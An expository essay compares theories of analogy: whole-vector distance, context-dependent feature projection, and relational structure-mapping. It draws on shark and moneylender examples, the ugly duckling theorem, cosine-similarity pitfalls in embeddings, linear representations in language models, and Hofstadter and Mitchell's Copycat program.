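# Analogy as distance between representations or as comparison by selected features: theory, experiments and evidence from language models

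## Two ways to model an analogy, with a worked example

An analogy is a comparison that holds in some respects and fails in others. When someone calls a moneylender a shark, listeners take this to mean that the moneylender preys on people, not that the moneylender has gills. The comparison is easy to follow even though moneylenders and sharks differ in almost every other respect.

One way to model the judgement that two such things are alike is as a distance. A mind or program holds a representation of each thing, meaning whatever stands for that thing inside it. The shark and the moneylender then count as alike to the extent that their whole representations are close together. In the other model, the mind or program first selects the features that matter at the moment, then compares only those. Some researchers accept neither model and hold that an analogy matches relations between things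 rather than the things themselves. In *Similarity is like analogy*, Gentner and Markman (1995) described a similar set of rival models for similarity in general: measuring mental distance, counting matching and mismatching features, and their own proposal, aligning relational structures.

### Vectors, distance and cosine similarity

Talk of distance needs representations that have positions, and the usual device is the vector, which is a list of numbers. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues found that the emotional colouring of words varies along three dimensions: how pleasant a word is, how intense, and how much control it suggests. On scales of this kind, in the table that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, print, *heartbreak* becomes (2.5, 5.7, 3.6) and *courageous* becomes (8.0, 5.5, 7.4). Each list fixes a point in a three-dimensional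 space. The straight-line or Euclidean distance between two points a and b comes from subtracting the lists number by number, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

An embedding is a vector that a model learns for a word, text or object, so that similar uses get similar vectors. A simpler kind of vector consists of counts. Jurafsky and Martin count how often *pie*, *data* and *computer* appear near a given word in Wikipedia, which gives (442, 8, 2) for *cherry*, (5, 1683, 1670) for *digital* and (5, 3982, 3325) for *information*. Learned embeddings for single words are denser and typically have 50 to 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning by itself.

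These counts also show why researchers often prefer angles to straight lines. The straight-line distance from *digital* to *information* is about 2,833, and from *digital* to *cherry* only about 2,404, which is absurd. The cause is that *information* has much larger counts than *digital*, so its vector is longer, although it points almost the same way. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which one gets by multiplying the lists number by number, adding up, and dividing by both lengths:

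$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{|a|\,|b|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The cosine is 0.996 for *digital* and *information* and 0.018 for *digital* and *cherry*. Here, "raw distance" means either straight-line distance or angle, provided the measure includes every dimension without reweighting any.

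### The shark, the dolphin and the moneylender

A feature is a property that a thing can have or lack, or have to some degree. Take three of them, each on a scale from 0 to 9: lives in the sea, has fins, preys on others. With invented numbers, let the shark be (9, 9, 8), the dolphin (9, 9, 3) and the moneylender (0, 0, 8). (Dolphins do hunt. The 3 stands for their reputation.)

The shark and the dolphin differ only on preying, by 5, so their distance is 5. The shark and the moneylender have the same preying score but differ by 9 on each of the other two features, so their distance is √(81 + 81), or about 12.7. Cosine similarity also places the dolphin closer to the shark. This order is surely right as a judgement of overall resemblance, but it doesn't help explain the remark about the moneylender. If we keep only the preying score, the shark and the moneylender both have 8 and the dolphin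 has 3, so the moneylender is now closer to the shark than the dolphin is.

| Pair | Distance, all three features | Cosine similarity, all three features | Distance, preying only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark and dolphin | 5 | 0.95 | 5 |
| Shark and moneylender | 12.7 | 0.53 | 0 |

A projection keeps only the part of a vector that lies along chosen directions and discards the rest. Those directions span a smaller space, or subspace, which here is a single line. Features can also be given less weight instead of being discarded entirely. Salience is the weight a feature gets in a particular comparison, and the distance can include it by multiplying each squared difference by a weight. If preying has a weight of 1 and the other two features each have a weight of w, the distance from shark to dolphin stays at 5, while the distance from shark to moneylender becomes √(162w), which is less than 5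 when w is below about 0.15. Setting w = 1 gives the raw distance, and setting w = 0 gives the distance after the projection above. The two models differ in whether the weights stay fixed or change from one comparison to the next.

The example illustrates the projection model's claim but is not evidence for it, because whoever invents the numbers can choose the outcome. Suppose the list had included seven predatory traits (vicious, tenacious and so on) instead of one, with the same scores on each. The shark would then be about 13.2 from the dolphin and still 12.7 from the moneylender, so the moneylender would be closer by raw distance, without any projection. Raw distance therefore carries any bias in the choice of dimensions. Similarly, the projection model's result depends on which feature the listener keeps. If the listener had kept fins instead of preying, the shark and the dolphin would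 have matched perfectly and the moneylender would have been 9 away. Unless the model includes an account of why the listener selects preying, it can fit any judgement after the fact.

### Projection and selection in learned vectors

Learned embeddings, unlike the lists in the invented example, have no separate slot for size or danger, so projecting onto size requires first finding a feature direction, a direction in the space along which size varies. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, did this with opposites. They took the vectors for *large*, *big* and *huge*, subtracted those for *small*, *little* and *tiny* in all nine combinations, and averaged the differences to get a line running from small to large. The inner product of an animal's vector with that line (multiply number by number and add up) gives the animal's place on it. They objected that raw distance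 gives only one fixed number for each pair of words, whereas people think dolphins and alligators are fairly similar in size, somewhat different in intelligence and very different in danger.

Research on the insides of neural networks uses the same picture. One common assumption in that field, according to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, is that each feature has its own vector, and that projecting the network's internal state onto that vector approximately recovers how strongly the feature is present. A network could in principle represent a property in some other way.

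A model that can find directions must still choose the one a given comparison calls for. *Metaphor comprehension* (Kintsch, 2000) addresses this problem using the sentence "my lawyer is a shark", which is similar to the moneylender example. The psychologist Sam Glucksberg had argued that *shark* here names the category of predatory creatures. Kintsch replied that sharks belong to several categories, including fish, and that a model has to pick the right one without being told. He used vectors from latent semantic analysis, an early embedding method, applied to about 37,000 documents. The cosine between *shark* and *dolphin* is 0.74, while the cosine between *shark* and *lawyer* is −0.01. The raw comparison in the invented example therefore has a counterpart in vectors that were not built to illustrate it.

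Kintsch's procedure collects the 500 words nearest to *shark*, keeps the five among them that lie closest to *lawyer*, and averages those five with *shark* and *lawyer*. The resulting vector keeps its closeness to words about lawyers, picks up a little fishiness, and moves mainly towards *viciousness*. A plain average of *shark* and *lawyer* ends up closer to *fish* than to *viciousness*. Kintsch then ran the procedure on seven metaphors from an earlier experiment, and it gave sensible results for six. (It failed on "her marriage is an icebox", apparently because the documents contained too little about iceboxes.)

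This result is encouraging for the idea that context can select the relevant features, but with reservations. The procedure selects neighbouring words and does not discard dimensions, so it is related to projection but not an example of it. The result also depends on the number of neighbours used. With 100 instead of 500, the meaning of *lawyer* does not change at all, and with 1,500 the fish properties start to come back. Kintsch also relied on intuition or the dictionary to choose the words used to judge the results.

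### Attributes and relations

Preying involves two parties, which a single score for "preys on others" doesn't capture. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) distinguishes attributes, which belong to one thing ("x is large"), from relations, which hold between two or more ("x collides with y"). Read as a relation, the remark about the moneylender compares the moneylender and the borrower with the shark and its prey. The moneylender and the shark are alike in their roles, since each preys on the other member of its pair.

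Logic does not settle which reading is correct. Gentner grants in the same paper that one can always rewrite a relation as a property of a single thing, as "preys on others" does here, and treats the distinction as one about how people represent the matter. The shark example therefore cannot decide between projection and relations, because the moneylender fits both. An arithmetic example is slightly more informative. In 3 : 6 :: 2 : 4, all that matters is that the second number is twice the first, and people do not find this analogy better than 3 : 6 :: 200 : 400, even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. This is evidence against any model that adds up resemblances between the corresponding numbers. A defender of projection could still answer that we are comparing whole pairs, and that a pair has its ratio as a feature. That answer works for numbers, but someone has to compute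 the ratio before anything can be projected onto it.

### Several tasks under one name

Part of the dispute comes from the word "analogy", which covers several different tasks.

Similes and metaphors such as "billboards are like warts" name two things and leave the hearer to work out how they are alike. Gentner's 1983 paper contrasts "she's a giraffe", which conveys a single attribute, height, with A. E. Housman's remark that he could no more define poetry than a terrier can define a rat, which does not imply that the poet resembles a terrier. Psychologists also disagree about how a hearer understands a sentence of the form "A is a B". *The Development of Metaphor Comprehension and Its Relationship with Relational Verbal Reasoning* describes two views. In one, the hearer makes a real comparison based on analogy. In the other, Glucksberg's, the hearer puts A into a category made up on the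 spot.

A four-term analogy has the form "A is to B as C is to what?" For example, the answer to "apple is to tree as grape is to what?" is *vine*. The solver has to take the relation between A and B and apply it to C.

In a letter-string puzzle, the solver sees how one string changes, such as *abc* to *abd*, and must change another string, such as *ijk*, in the same way. These puzzles need almost no knowledge of the world, which is why Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell used them for their program Copycat.

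A mapping between whole situations pairs many parts at once. In the analogy between the hydrogen atom and the solar system, the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet. The relations of attracting and revolving around carry over, but the sun's colour and heat do not.

A model may fit one of these tasks and fail another. Projection onto height handles the giraffe very well, but it is hard to see which single line would handle the atom. Kintsch confined the shark model to sentences of the form "A is a B" and allowed that some metaphors, especially literary ones, may require more deliberate analogical reasoning, so a failure with the atom would not count against Kintsch's view. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are similar. The giraffe is not an analogy under that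 definition, so a model's success with it would not count against Gentner's view.

### Four candidate models and the evidence that bears on them

Four models are in contention:

- Raw distance makes two things analogous to the degree that their whole vectors lie close together.
- The parallelogram rule, which applies to four-term problems, answers with the word whose vector is nearest to B − A + C, so that *tree* − *apple* + *grape* should land near *vine*.
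- Comparison after projection first keeps the directions that matter in the context and then measures distance within them.
- Alignment of relations, which Gentner calls structure-mapping, pairs the parts of two situations so that the same relations hold among them, and largely ignores what the parts are like.

Logic and geometry can show that a model is unable to produce some pattern, whatever its parameter values. For example, Gentner and Clement (1988), in *Evidence for Relational Selectivity in the Interpretation of Analogy and Metaphor*, argue that a space of dimensions can express that a hawk is larger than a dove but has no good way to express that the hawk pursues the dove. Such arguments cannot show which of the remaining models people use. A working computer program proves that a mechanism is enough to produce certain answers, but people may reach the same answers by a different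 mechanism.

Experiments on people give more direct evidence of the mechanism, particularly when they measure response times. Kintsch cites one in which people took longer to confirm that sharks are good swimmers after reading "my lawyer is a shark" than after reading that the hammerhead is a shark. We would expect this delay if understanding the metaphor makes swimming less prominent, but a fixed raw distance does not explain it.

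A model of analogy can fail to predict people's answers either because it is a bad account of analogy or because people are poor at producing words that preserve the relation. *Parallelograms Strike Back* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) raises this point about the parallelogram rule, which earlier work had found to predict poorly the words people supply in four-term problems. Telling the two explanations apart requires ratings of how good the answers are as well as a record of which answers people gave.

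Tests on word vectors show whether the information for a comparison is present and whether a given rule can extract it, but not whether anything uses it. A line from *small* to *large* inside a language model may sort animals correctly even if the model never uses that line. To find out, researchers have to change the part of the model's internal state that lies along the line and see whether its answers change.

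## Arguments from logic and geometry

### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that "A is similar to B" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the respect in which A and B are similar. If two things need to share only one property to be similar, then everything is similar to everything, and if they must share all their properties, then each thing is similar only to itself. Goodman compared this to saying that something moves, which is incomplete without a frame of reference.

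A frame of reference completes the statement that something moves, but specifying how two things are similar makes the word "similar" unnecessary. For example, "the moneylender is similar to the shark in preying on others" amounts to "both prey on others". Goodman concluded that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled".

The features by which people judge similarity change with the person and the moment. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may group the luggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight and the passengers by destination. Goodman also imagined three glasses, one of water, one of water dyed red and one of colourless hydrochloric acid. The plain water and the acid look most alike, but a thirsty person will group the two glasses of water.

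These examples count against raw distance as a general model of similarity, since one number for each pair of suitcases can't match both the pilot's and the passenger's judgments. They are a weaker objection to using distance under fixed conditions. Goodman accepted that if several laboratory methods produce closely matching maps of, say, colours, nearness on the map is a fair standard of similarity in that setting. The examples also don't establish the projection model. Goodman suggested that metaphor may explain likeness, rather than likeness explaining metaphor. Any sound is like a soft material in some way, so likeness alone can't explain why people call some sounds soft, and calling them soft may be what makes the likeness stand out. If the same goes for sharks, a listener gets "preys on others" from the metaphor, and a model can't treat it as an input.

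### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling", from 1969, shows that counting shared properties cannot measure similarity unless one first specifies the respect in which things are compared. The name comes from Hans Christian Andersen's story, because without a specified respect, the count makes an ugly duckling and a swan as similar as two swans.

For example, two yes-or-no features, living in the sea and preying on others, sort things into four types: sharks (both), dolphins (sea only, going by reputation), moneylenders (preying only) and librarians (neither). If every set of types counts as a predicate, there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates, from the empty set, true of nothing, to the full set, true of everything. Two things of different types share a predicate when its set contains both their types. Each of the other two types may be in the set or out of it, so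 any such pair shares 2 × 2 = 4 predicates.

| Shared by shark and moneylender | Shared by shark and librarian |
|---|---|
| preys on others | lives in the sea if and only if it preys on others |
| preys on others or lives in the sea | lives in the sea or does not prey on others |
| preys on others or lives on land | preys on others or lives on land |
| is anything at all | is anything at all |

Each member of a pair also has four predicates that the other lacks. Any two types therefore share 4 of the 12 predicates that apply to at least one of them, or one third. With n types, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ possible predicates.

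In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson examined several principled ways to exclude predicates that don't seem to name real properties, such as "lives in the sea if and only if it preys on others", and found that they don't help. If we keep only the properties that something has, the proportion is still one third. If we keep only the narrowest predicates, one for each type, then two things of different types never share any, so their resemblance is always zero. Blumson argues that the philosopher David Armstrong's influential theory, which admits conjunctions of properties but no negative or disjunctive properties, also leaves each thing with at most one property.

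Blumson's solution is to weight properties by how natural or important they are. If "preys on others" has a weight of 10 and every other predicate a weight of 1, the shark shares a total of 13 with the moneylender and only 4 with the dolphin. Keeping only the two original features is also a weighting, one that gives the other fourteen predicates a weight of zero. Goodman had already considered weights and objected that importance changes with every shift of context and interest.

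Raw distance is compatible with the theorem only because choosing its dimensions already gives some features more weight than others. The theorem does not establish which weights people use, or whether they use the same weights from one comparison to the next.

### A fixed projection is another distance

In vector spaces the weights take a definite form. Write a projection as a matrix P, which turns a vector x into Px. The squared distance between two things after projection is

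$$|Px-Py|^2=(x-y)^\top P^\top P\,(x-y)=(x-y)^\top W\,(x-y),\qquad W=P^\top P$$

The diagonal entries of the matrix W are salience weights, and the off-diagonal entries allow for directions at an angle to the axes. If W is the identity matrix, the formula gives unweighted straight-line distance. If W has a single 1, in the position for preying, and zeros elsewhere, it gives the preying-only comparison of the shark and the moneylender. Conversely, any symmetric W that never produces a negative squared distance can be written as PᵀP for some matrix P, so every such weighted distance is an ordinary distance between transformed vectors.

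Applying the same projection W to everything therefore just creates another embedding and measures raw distance in it. The projection model is a separate theory only if W changes with the task or the pair.

A fixed W has consequences that one can check against people's judgements:

- Symmetry: swapping x and y reverses the sign of x − y, which appears twice in the formula, so the distance stays the same.
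- The triangle inequality: Px, Py and Pz are points in an ordinary space, so going from Px to Pz by way of Py is never shorter than going directly.
- Independence from context: the formula contains x, y and W, and nothing about the occasion.

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgements break rules of this kind. If W can change, the last two rules no longer hold across comparisons. For example, the distance between the moneylender and the shark is 0 on preying, and the distance between the shark and the dolphin is 0 on fins. But the moneylender and the dolphin differ by 5 on preying and by 9 on fins, so on either feature the direct distance is greater than 0 + 0. The triangle inequality still holds within any one context. A violation found in an experiment is therefore evidence against a fixed W, but it is evidence against distance within a context only if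 the context stayed the same throughout the experiment.

Even if the weights change from pair to pair, the distance is the same in both directions as long as they depend only on which two things are present. Yet "the moneylender is a shark" and "the shark is a moneylender" differ in meaning. One way to capture this is to make W depend on which thing is the subject and which is the standard of comparison. Suppose we add a feature "lends money", with a score of 9 for the moneylender and 0 for the shark, and the noun after "is a" selects the feature. The first sentence then gives a distance of 0 on preying, and the second gives 9 on lending. Another way is to apply a different projection to each thing before comparing them, as attention heads (the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words bear on the current one) do.

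A projection model with no restriction on W rules out almost nothing. Suppose a listener may project onto any single direction. If that direction makes an angle θ with x − y, the projected distance is |x − y| · |cos θ|, so the choice of direction can give any pair any distance from zero up to the full raw distance. This is a geometric version of Goodman's remark that anything is in some way like anything else.

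### Stretching an axis

Cosine similarity doesn't avoid the problem of weights, because it ignores the overall length of each vector but still depends on the relative scale of the axes. If the shark, the dolphin and the moneylender from the earlier example are scored only on fins and preying, their vectors are (9, 8), (9, 3) and (0, 8). Scoring preying from 0 to 27 instead of 0 to 9 multiplies the second number in each vector by 3.

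| | Cosine, original scale | Cosine, preying × 3 | Distance, original scale | Distance, preying × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark and dolphin | 0.92 | 0.91 | 5 | 15 |
| Shark and moneylender | 0.66 | 0.94 | 9 | 9 |

Changing the unit changes the shark's nearest neighbour from the dolphin to the moneylender by either measure, although the three themselves are the same as before. Rotating the whole space or stretching every axis equally would not have changed the cosines. Stretching one axis is equivalent to choosing a different W.

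Training does not always determine the scale of each dimension in learned embeddings. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies a simple kind of recommender system that gives each user and each item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the inner product of the two. For a user at (2, 3) and an item at (4, 5), the prediction is 8 + 15 = 23. If we double the first number for all users and halve it for all items, the vectors become (4, 3) and (2, 5). The prediction is still 8 + 15 = 23, but the cosines between items have changed. With one common training objective, any such rescaling fits the data equally well, so the cosines are arbitrary. When the model has as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

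Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Three reasonable rescalings of the same trained model gave very different similarities between the items. A second training objective, which penalises large user vectors and large item vectors separately, rules out such rescaling, but they left open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of meaning. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expected deep networks to have similar problems or worse.

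*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem is a mismatch between the training objective and the measure. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, rescaling the axes will generally break that constraint, so the freedom to rescale disappears. Normalizing the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions. The reply disagrees with Steck and colleagues less than its title suggests, since they also traced the problem to the freedom in the embeddings and listed training on cosine similarity among the remedies. For text embeddings, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a way to check whether cosine is reliable for a given model, based on how unevenly the model's vectors spread over the available directions.

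Even when training fully determines the cosines, they still depend on one fixed weighting. Bouhsine's remedy makes the measure well defined, but it can't make one measure suit both the pilot and the passenger.

### An inner product for language models

A language model's word vectors can be transformed without changing its predictions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) starts from the model's last step, which computes a vector λ for the text so far and has a vector γ for each word that could come next. The model turns the inner products λᵀγ into probabilities. If every γ is replaced by Aγ and every λ by (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix, all the probabilities stay the same. Training depends on the vectors only through those probabilities, so it gives no reason to expect ordinary angles between word vectors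 to mean anything.

Park and colleagues therefore chose an inner product on a principle of their own. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays put. Language and gender are separable in this sense, because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't make both changes at once. The principle is that separable concepts should be perpendicular, and an inner product that makes them so is a causal inner product. To find one, they assumed that the gender of a word picked at random from the vocabulary tells us little about its language, and likewise for other separable concepts. This leads to the formula

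$$\langle \gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C=\gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma'$$

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction. Its inverse shrinks the directions in which words vary a lot and stretches the others, an operation known as whitening.

They tried this on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, word pairs such as *king* and *queen* differed in roughly the same direction. Most concept directions were close to perpendicular under the causal inner product, with clear exceptions among related concepts such as verb forms. To their surprise, the ordinary inner product also did fairly well in LLaMA-2, but it failed to reflect meaning in a second model, Gemma-2B, where the causal one still worked.

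The perpendicular directions are weak evidence. Word vectors in LLaMA-2 have 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular by chance, with a cosine typically within about 0.02 of zero. Park's group extended the method to more than 900 concepts in hierarchies, such as animal and mammal, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025). *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) then showed that nonsensical random categories form the same shapes, and that even the word vectors of an untrained model do so after whitening. The finding that word pairs share a direction has better support. Park and colleagues compared each pair with a direction estimated from the other pairs, and unrelated random vectors would not agree in that way.

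Results on whether whitening is useful are mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Without whitening, the features it produced from a model's word vectors had no coherent meaning. *Concepts Whisper* (2026), however, reports no benefit from adding whitening when mapping concept directions from one language to another, across 17 models and four language pairs. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, add that Park's theory covers only a model's last layer, so it doesn't support conclusions about earlier layers. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a different inner product for the vectors in those earlier layers.

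*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a general rule for such cases. If a measured quantity can change when a model's parameters change but all its outputs stay the same, that quantity is a property of the particular parameters, not of the function the model computes. One such change of parameters alters the cosines between the vectors that an attention head compares, but not the head's own comparison score. It also leaves the vectors that pass from layer to layer unchanged, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines measured there. Yao and colleagues concede that the geometry of a trained model's actual parameters is a fact about that model, but they would want to see the same geometry in repeated training runs before anyone generalises from it.

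Making all separable concepts perpendicular fixes the angles between their directions but still leaves as many free numbers as the space has dimensions. These numbers are salience weights, which determine how much a step along each concept direction counts, and Park and colleagues had no principle for setting them. Once they are set, the causal inner product is one more fixed W. For the choice between distance and projection, these free weights may be the most important detail in Park's paper.

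### The circularity objection

If W changes, something must determine how. Suppose the listener projects onto preying because the moneylender and the shark both prey on others. To know that, the listener must already have compared the two and found the point of the comparison. The projection then only measures the result of another process. Goodman ended with a similar complaint, that explaining similarity often requires the very thing similarity was supposed to explain.

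In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) quote Tversky's acknowledgement that the list of relevant features in his model is the product of "a prior process of extraction and compilation". Critics of similarity hold that this prior process is what needs explaining. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner argue that the act of comparing two things systematically determines the respects in which they are compared.

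The objection doesn't show that projection is false, because features could be selected by something simpler than an analogy, such as an instruction ("compare these by weight"), a habit, or a crude measure of association between words. A regress arises if selecting features takes another analogy, for instance with an earlier occasion on which preying mattered, because that analogy needs its own feature weights, and so on until some step doesn't require an analogy.

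One way to end the circularity favours the third model, alignment of relations. Gentner and Medina (1998), in *Similarity and the development of rules*, point out that two descriptions can be aligned without knowing the point of the comparison in advance. A program can start with every local match it finds, including ones that contradict each other, and then keep the matches that fit together into a connected whole. The respects in which the descriptions are similar emerge only at the end. If people work this way, alignment explains the comparison, and a projection onto the resulting features adds little.

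A projection model that is to stand on its own must therefore supply:

- a stock of candidate features or directions, fixed before anyone judges the comparison, since the ugly duckling theorem shows that an unrestricted stock makes all pairs equally alike;
- a scale for those directions, since stretching an axis can change which thing is nearest;
- a rule that takes the context and the two items, in their roles, and returns W, using only information available before the analogy is understood;
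- predictions for new comparisons with the rule held constant, including some that could fail.

Kintsch's procedure for "my lawyer is a shark" partly meets these requirements. It draws on the vocabulary of a large body of text, measures similarity by the cosine between vectors made without metaphors in mind, and gives the two nouns different roles. It meets the last requirement least well, because Kintsch tried few metaphors and the outcome depended heavily on the number of neighbours.

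## Computer models: Hofstadter's account and the Copycat program

The circularity objection applies only if a mind must finish selecting features before comparing. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has long argued that selecting and comparing happen together, each revising the other. He and Melanie Mitchell, then a doctoral student, built the program Copycat to show how this could work.

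### Concepts as bundles of analogies

In his 2001 essay *Analogy as the Core of Cognition*, reprinted online as *Presidential Lectures*, Hofstadter calls analogy "the very blue that fills the whole sky of cognition", whereas cognitive scientists usually treat it as one kind of reasoning among several. He claims that every concept is a tightly packed bundle of analogies, and that thinking consists of moving from one bundle to another by analogy.

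Hofstadter uses the word *shadow* as an example. It usually means the dark patch behind an object in sunlight, but English speakers also talk of a mountain range's rain shadow, the dry land on the side that the rain doesn't reach. The green patch under a tree after a snowfall could also be called a snow shadow. Hofstadter extends the word to a population shadow, the long shortage of births in a group after a war has killed many of its members. Light, rain, snow and births have few attributes in common, but in each case something keeps a flow from reaching a region. For Hofstadter, the concept is the package of analogies linking such cases, with no sharp line between the conventional uses and the new ones.

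Hofstadter counts even ordinary recognition as analogy. No two dogs are exactly alike, so recognising a new one means matching it inexactly to an existing category. *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), by Hofstadter and the psychologist Emmanuel Sander, develops this idea. In one of its examples, a child's concept of *mother* begins with a single person and widens through successive analogies to include other people's mothers and then figurative ones.

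The 2001 essay describes the way one thought leads to the next as a loop. A person retrieves an item from long-term memory and unpacks some of its parts into short-term memory, and perceiving those parts activates further items by analogy. Hofstadter once tried to rearrange the surname *Kolodner* into an English word and hoped it might start with the unlikely *kn*. As that hope faded, he remembered waiting, some fifteen years earlier, at the tip of a long pier in a Danish fishing village in case a friend arriving by train looked there. An anagram and a pier would be far apart on most measures of distance, but the two episodes match because each contained a romantic long shot, a duller alternative and a growing sense of failure. This is only an anecdote, but a theory of analogy should be able to explain how one episode could bring the other to mind.

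Hofstadter often describes concepts in spatial terms, but gives them complicated shapes. The Italian word *suggerimento* can mean a piece of advice, a prompt to an actor on stage or, in football commentary, a pass that invites a team-mate to try to score. Hofstadter compares a concept like this to a molecule, with several nuclei inside one irregular cloud. If that is right, distance from a single central point is a poor test of whether something falls under a concept.

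### High-level perception

In *Metacat*, a dissertation that Hofstadter supervised, Marshall (1999) distinguishes two levels of perception. Low-level perception processes raw sensory data, such as light intensities on the retina. In high-level perception, meaningful concepts play a critical role. In Hofstadter's example, someone reads a newspaper report about one group violently expelling another from a region and thinks of the phrase "ethnic cleansing", which the report never uses. The phrase might also occur to someone who heard the report or read it in Braille, so high-level perception doesn't depend on any one sense.

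Finding the gist of a situation in this way is, for Hofstadter, part of making an analogy, because the right description of one situation depends on what one compares it with. The string *iijjkk* contains six letters, but next to *abc* it is natural to see it as three pairs. Burns and Schreiner (1992), in *Analogy and Representation*, contrast this with most other computer models of analogy, which start from an existing representation of each situation and look for a mapping between them. In Copycat, building the representations and finding the mapping influence each other. (Hofstadter's group made this difference the centre of a 1992 critique of Gentner's structure-mapping.)

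### Letter strings and conceptual slippage

In one of Copycat's letter-string puzzles, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the task is to change *ijk* in the same way. Almost everyone answers *ijl*, using the rule that the rightmost letter is replaced by its successor, the next letter in the alphabet. The rule that the rightmost letter is replaced by *d* gives *ijd*, but few people find that answer satisfying.

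In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995) discuss a harder case, in which *aabc* changes to *aabd* and *ijkk* must be changed in the same way. Applied literally, the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" gives *ijkl*, which breaks up the double *k*. Many people prefer *ijll*, which treats the pair as a unit and so replaces the concept *letter* with *group of letters*. Others notice that *aabc* also has a double letter, at its left end. If *aa* corresponds to *kk*, then *c* corresponds to *i*, and *ijkk* is read from right to left, in reverse alphabetical order. The rule then becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which gives *hjkk*.

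A conceptual slippage replaces a concept that describes one situation with a related concept that describes the other. To get *hjkk*, *rightmost* slips to *leftmost* and *successor* slips to *predecessor*. The same two slippages applied to *ijk* in the first puzzle would give *hjk*, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call "downright bizarre", since nothing in that puzzle suggests reading the string backwards. The distance between *successor* and *predecessor* therefore can't be fixed, because it needs to be small in the puzzle that gives *hjkk* and large in the first puzzle.

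### How the program works

Copycat keeps its roughly 60 permanent concepts in a network called the Slipnet. They include the 26 letters, *successor*, *predecessor*, *leftmost*, *rightmost*, *group* and *opposite*. Each concept has an activation, a number representing its current relevance. Activation spreads to neighbouring concepts and decays over time. The links between concepts have lengths, and a shorter link makes a slippage between the two concepts more likely.

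Each link also has a label, which is itself a concept in the network. *Opposite*, for instance, labels the link between *left* and *right* and the link between *successor* and *predecessor*. Both links shrink when *opposite* becomes more active and return to their normal lengths when its activation decays.

The designers also gave each concept a fixed conceptual depth, based on how far it is from what can be read directly off the strings. *Opposite* is deeper than *successor*, which is deeper than the letter *a*. Deep concepts stay active longer and resist slipping, on the theory that good analogies preserve deep concepts and let shallow ones vary. This ranking often agrees with Gentner's, in which relations are more abstract than attributes, but Copycat treats the attribute *alphabetic-first* as deeper than the relation *successor*.

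A second part of the program, the Workspace, holds the puzzle. At the start it contains only the letters of the three strings, with the labels *leftmost* and *rightmost* on those at the ends. During a run the program adds:

- descriptions of letters, such as "middle";
- bonds between neighbouring letters in a string, such as "*j* is the successor of *i*";
- groups of bonded letters;
- bridges between parts of different strings, which mark those parts as counterparts.

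Copycat also records the reasons for each bridge. A bridge from *aa* to *kk* is based on an identity, because each is a pair of matching letters, and on a slippage from *leftmost* to *rightmost*. Copycat does not use the distance between *a* and *k* in the Slipnet for this bridge.

Small pieces of code called codelets do all the building. Some only estimate whether a possible bond, group or bridge is promising, while others build or destroy one. Some codelets look for any relationship, and those created by an active Slipnet concept look for instances of that concept. Codelets wait in a common pool, each with a number called its urgency. The program picks the next one at random, with more urgent codelets more likely to run. If it always picked the most urgent, it would abandon unlikely ideas without testing them.

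Hofstadter and Mitchell call the resulting search a parallel terraced scan. The program explores many readings of the puzzle at once, in stages. The first checks take little computation, so it can run them even on unlikely readings. Each reading that passes gets a check that takes more computation, and the program builds a structure only after several checks have succeeded.

A variable called temperature controls how random the choices are. It starts at 100, falls as the program builds coherent structures, and rises when they break up. Suppose one letter is twice as salient as another, meaning that it has twice as strong a claim on the codelets' attention. At a middling temperature a codelet is twice as likely to go to the more salient letter. At a very high temperature the odds are almost even, and at a very low one they are much greater than two to one. A simple formula with this behaviour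 is

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B}=\left(\frac{s_A}{s_B}\right)^{k}$$

where the s's are the saliences, the p's are the probabilities of choosing each letter, and k grows as the temperature falls. With a salience ratio of 2, the odds are about 1.07 to 1 for k = 0.1, 2 to 1 for k = 1, and 16 to 1 for k = 4.

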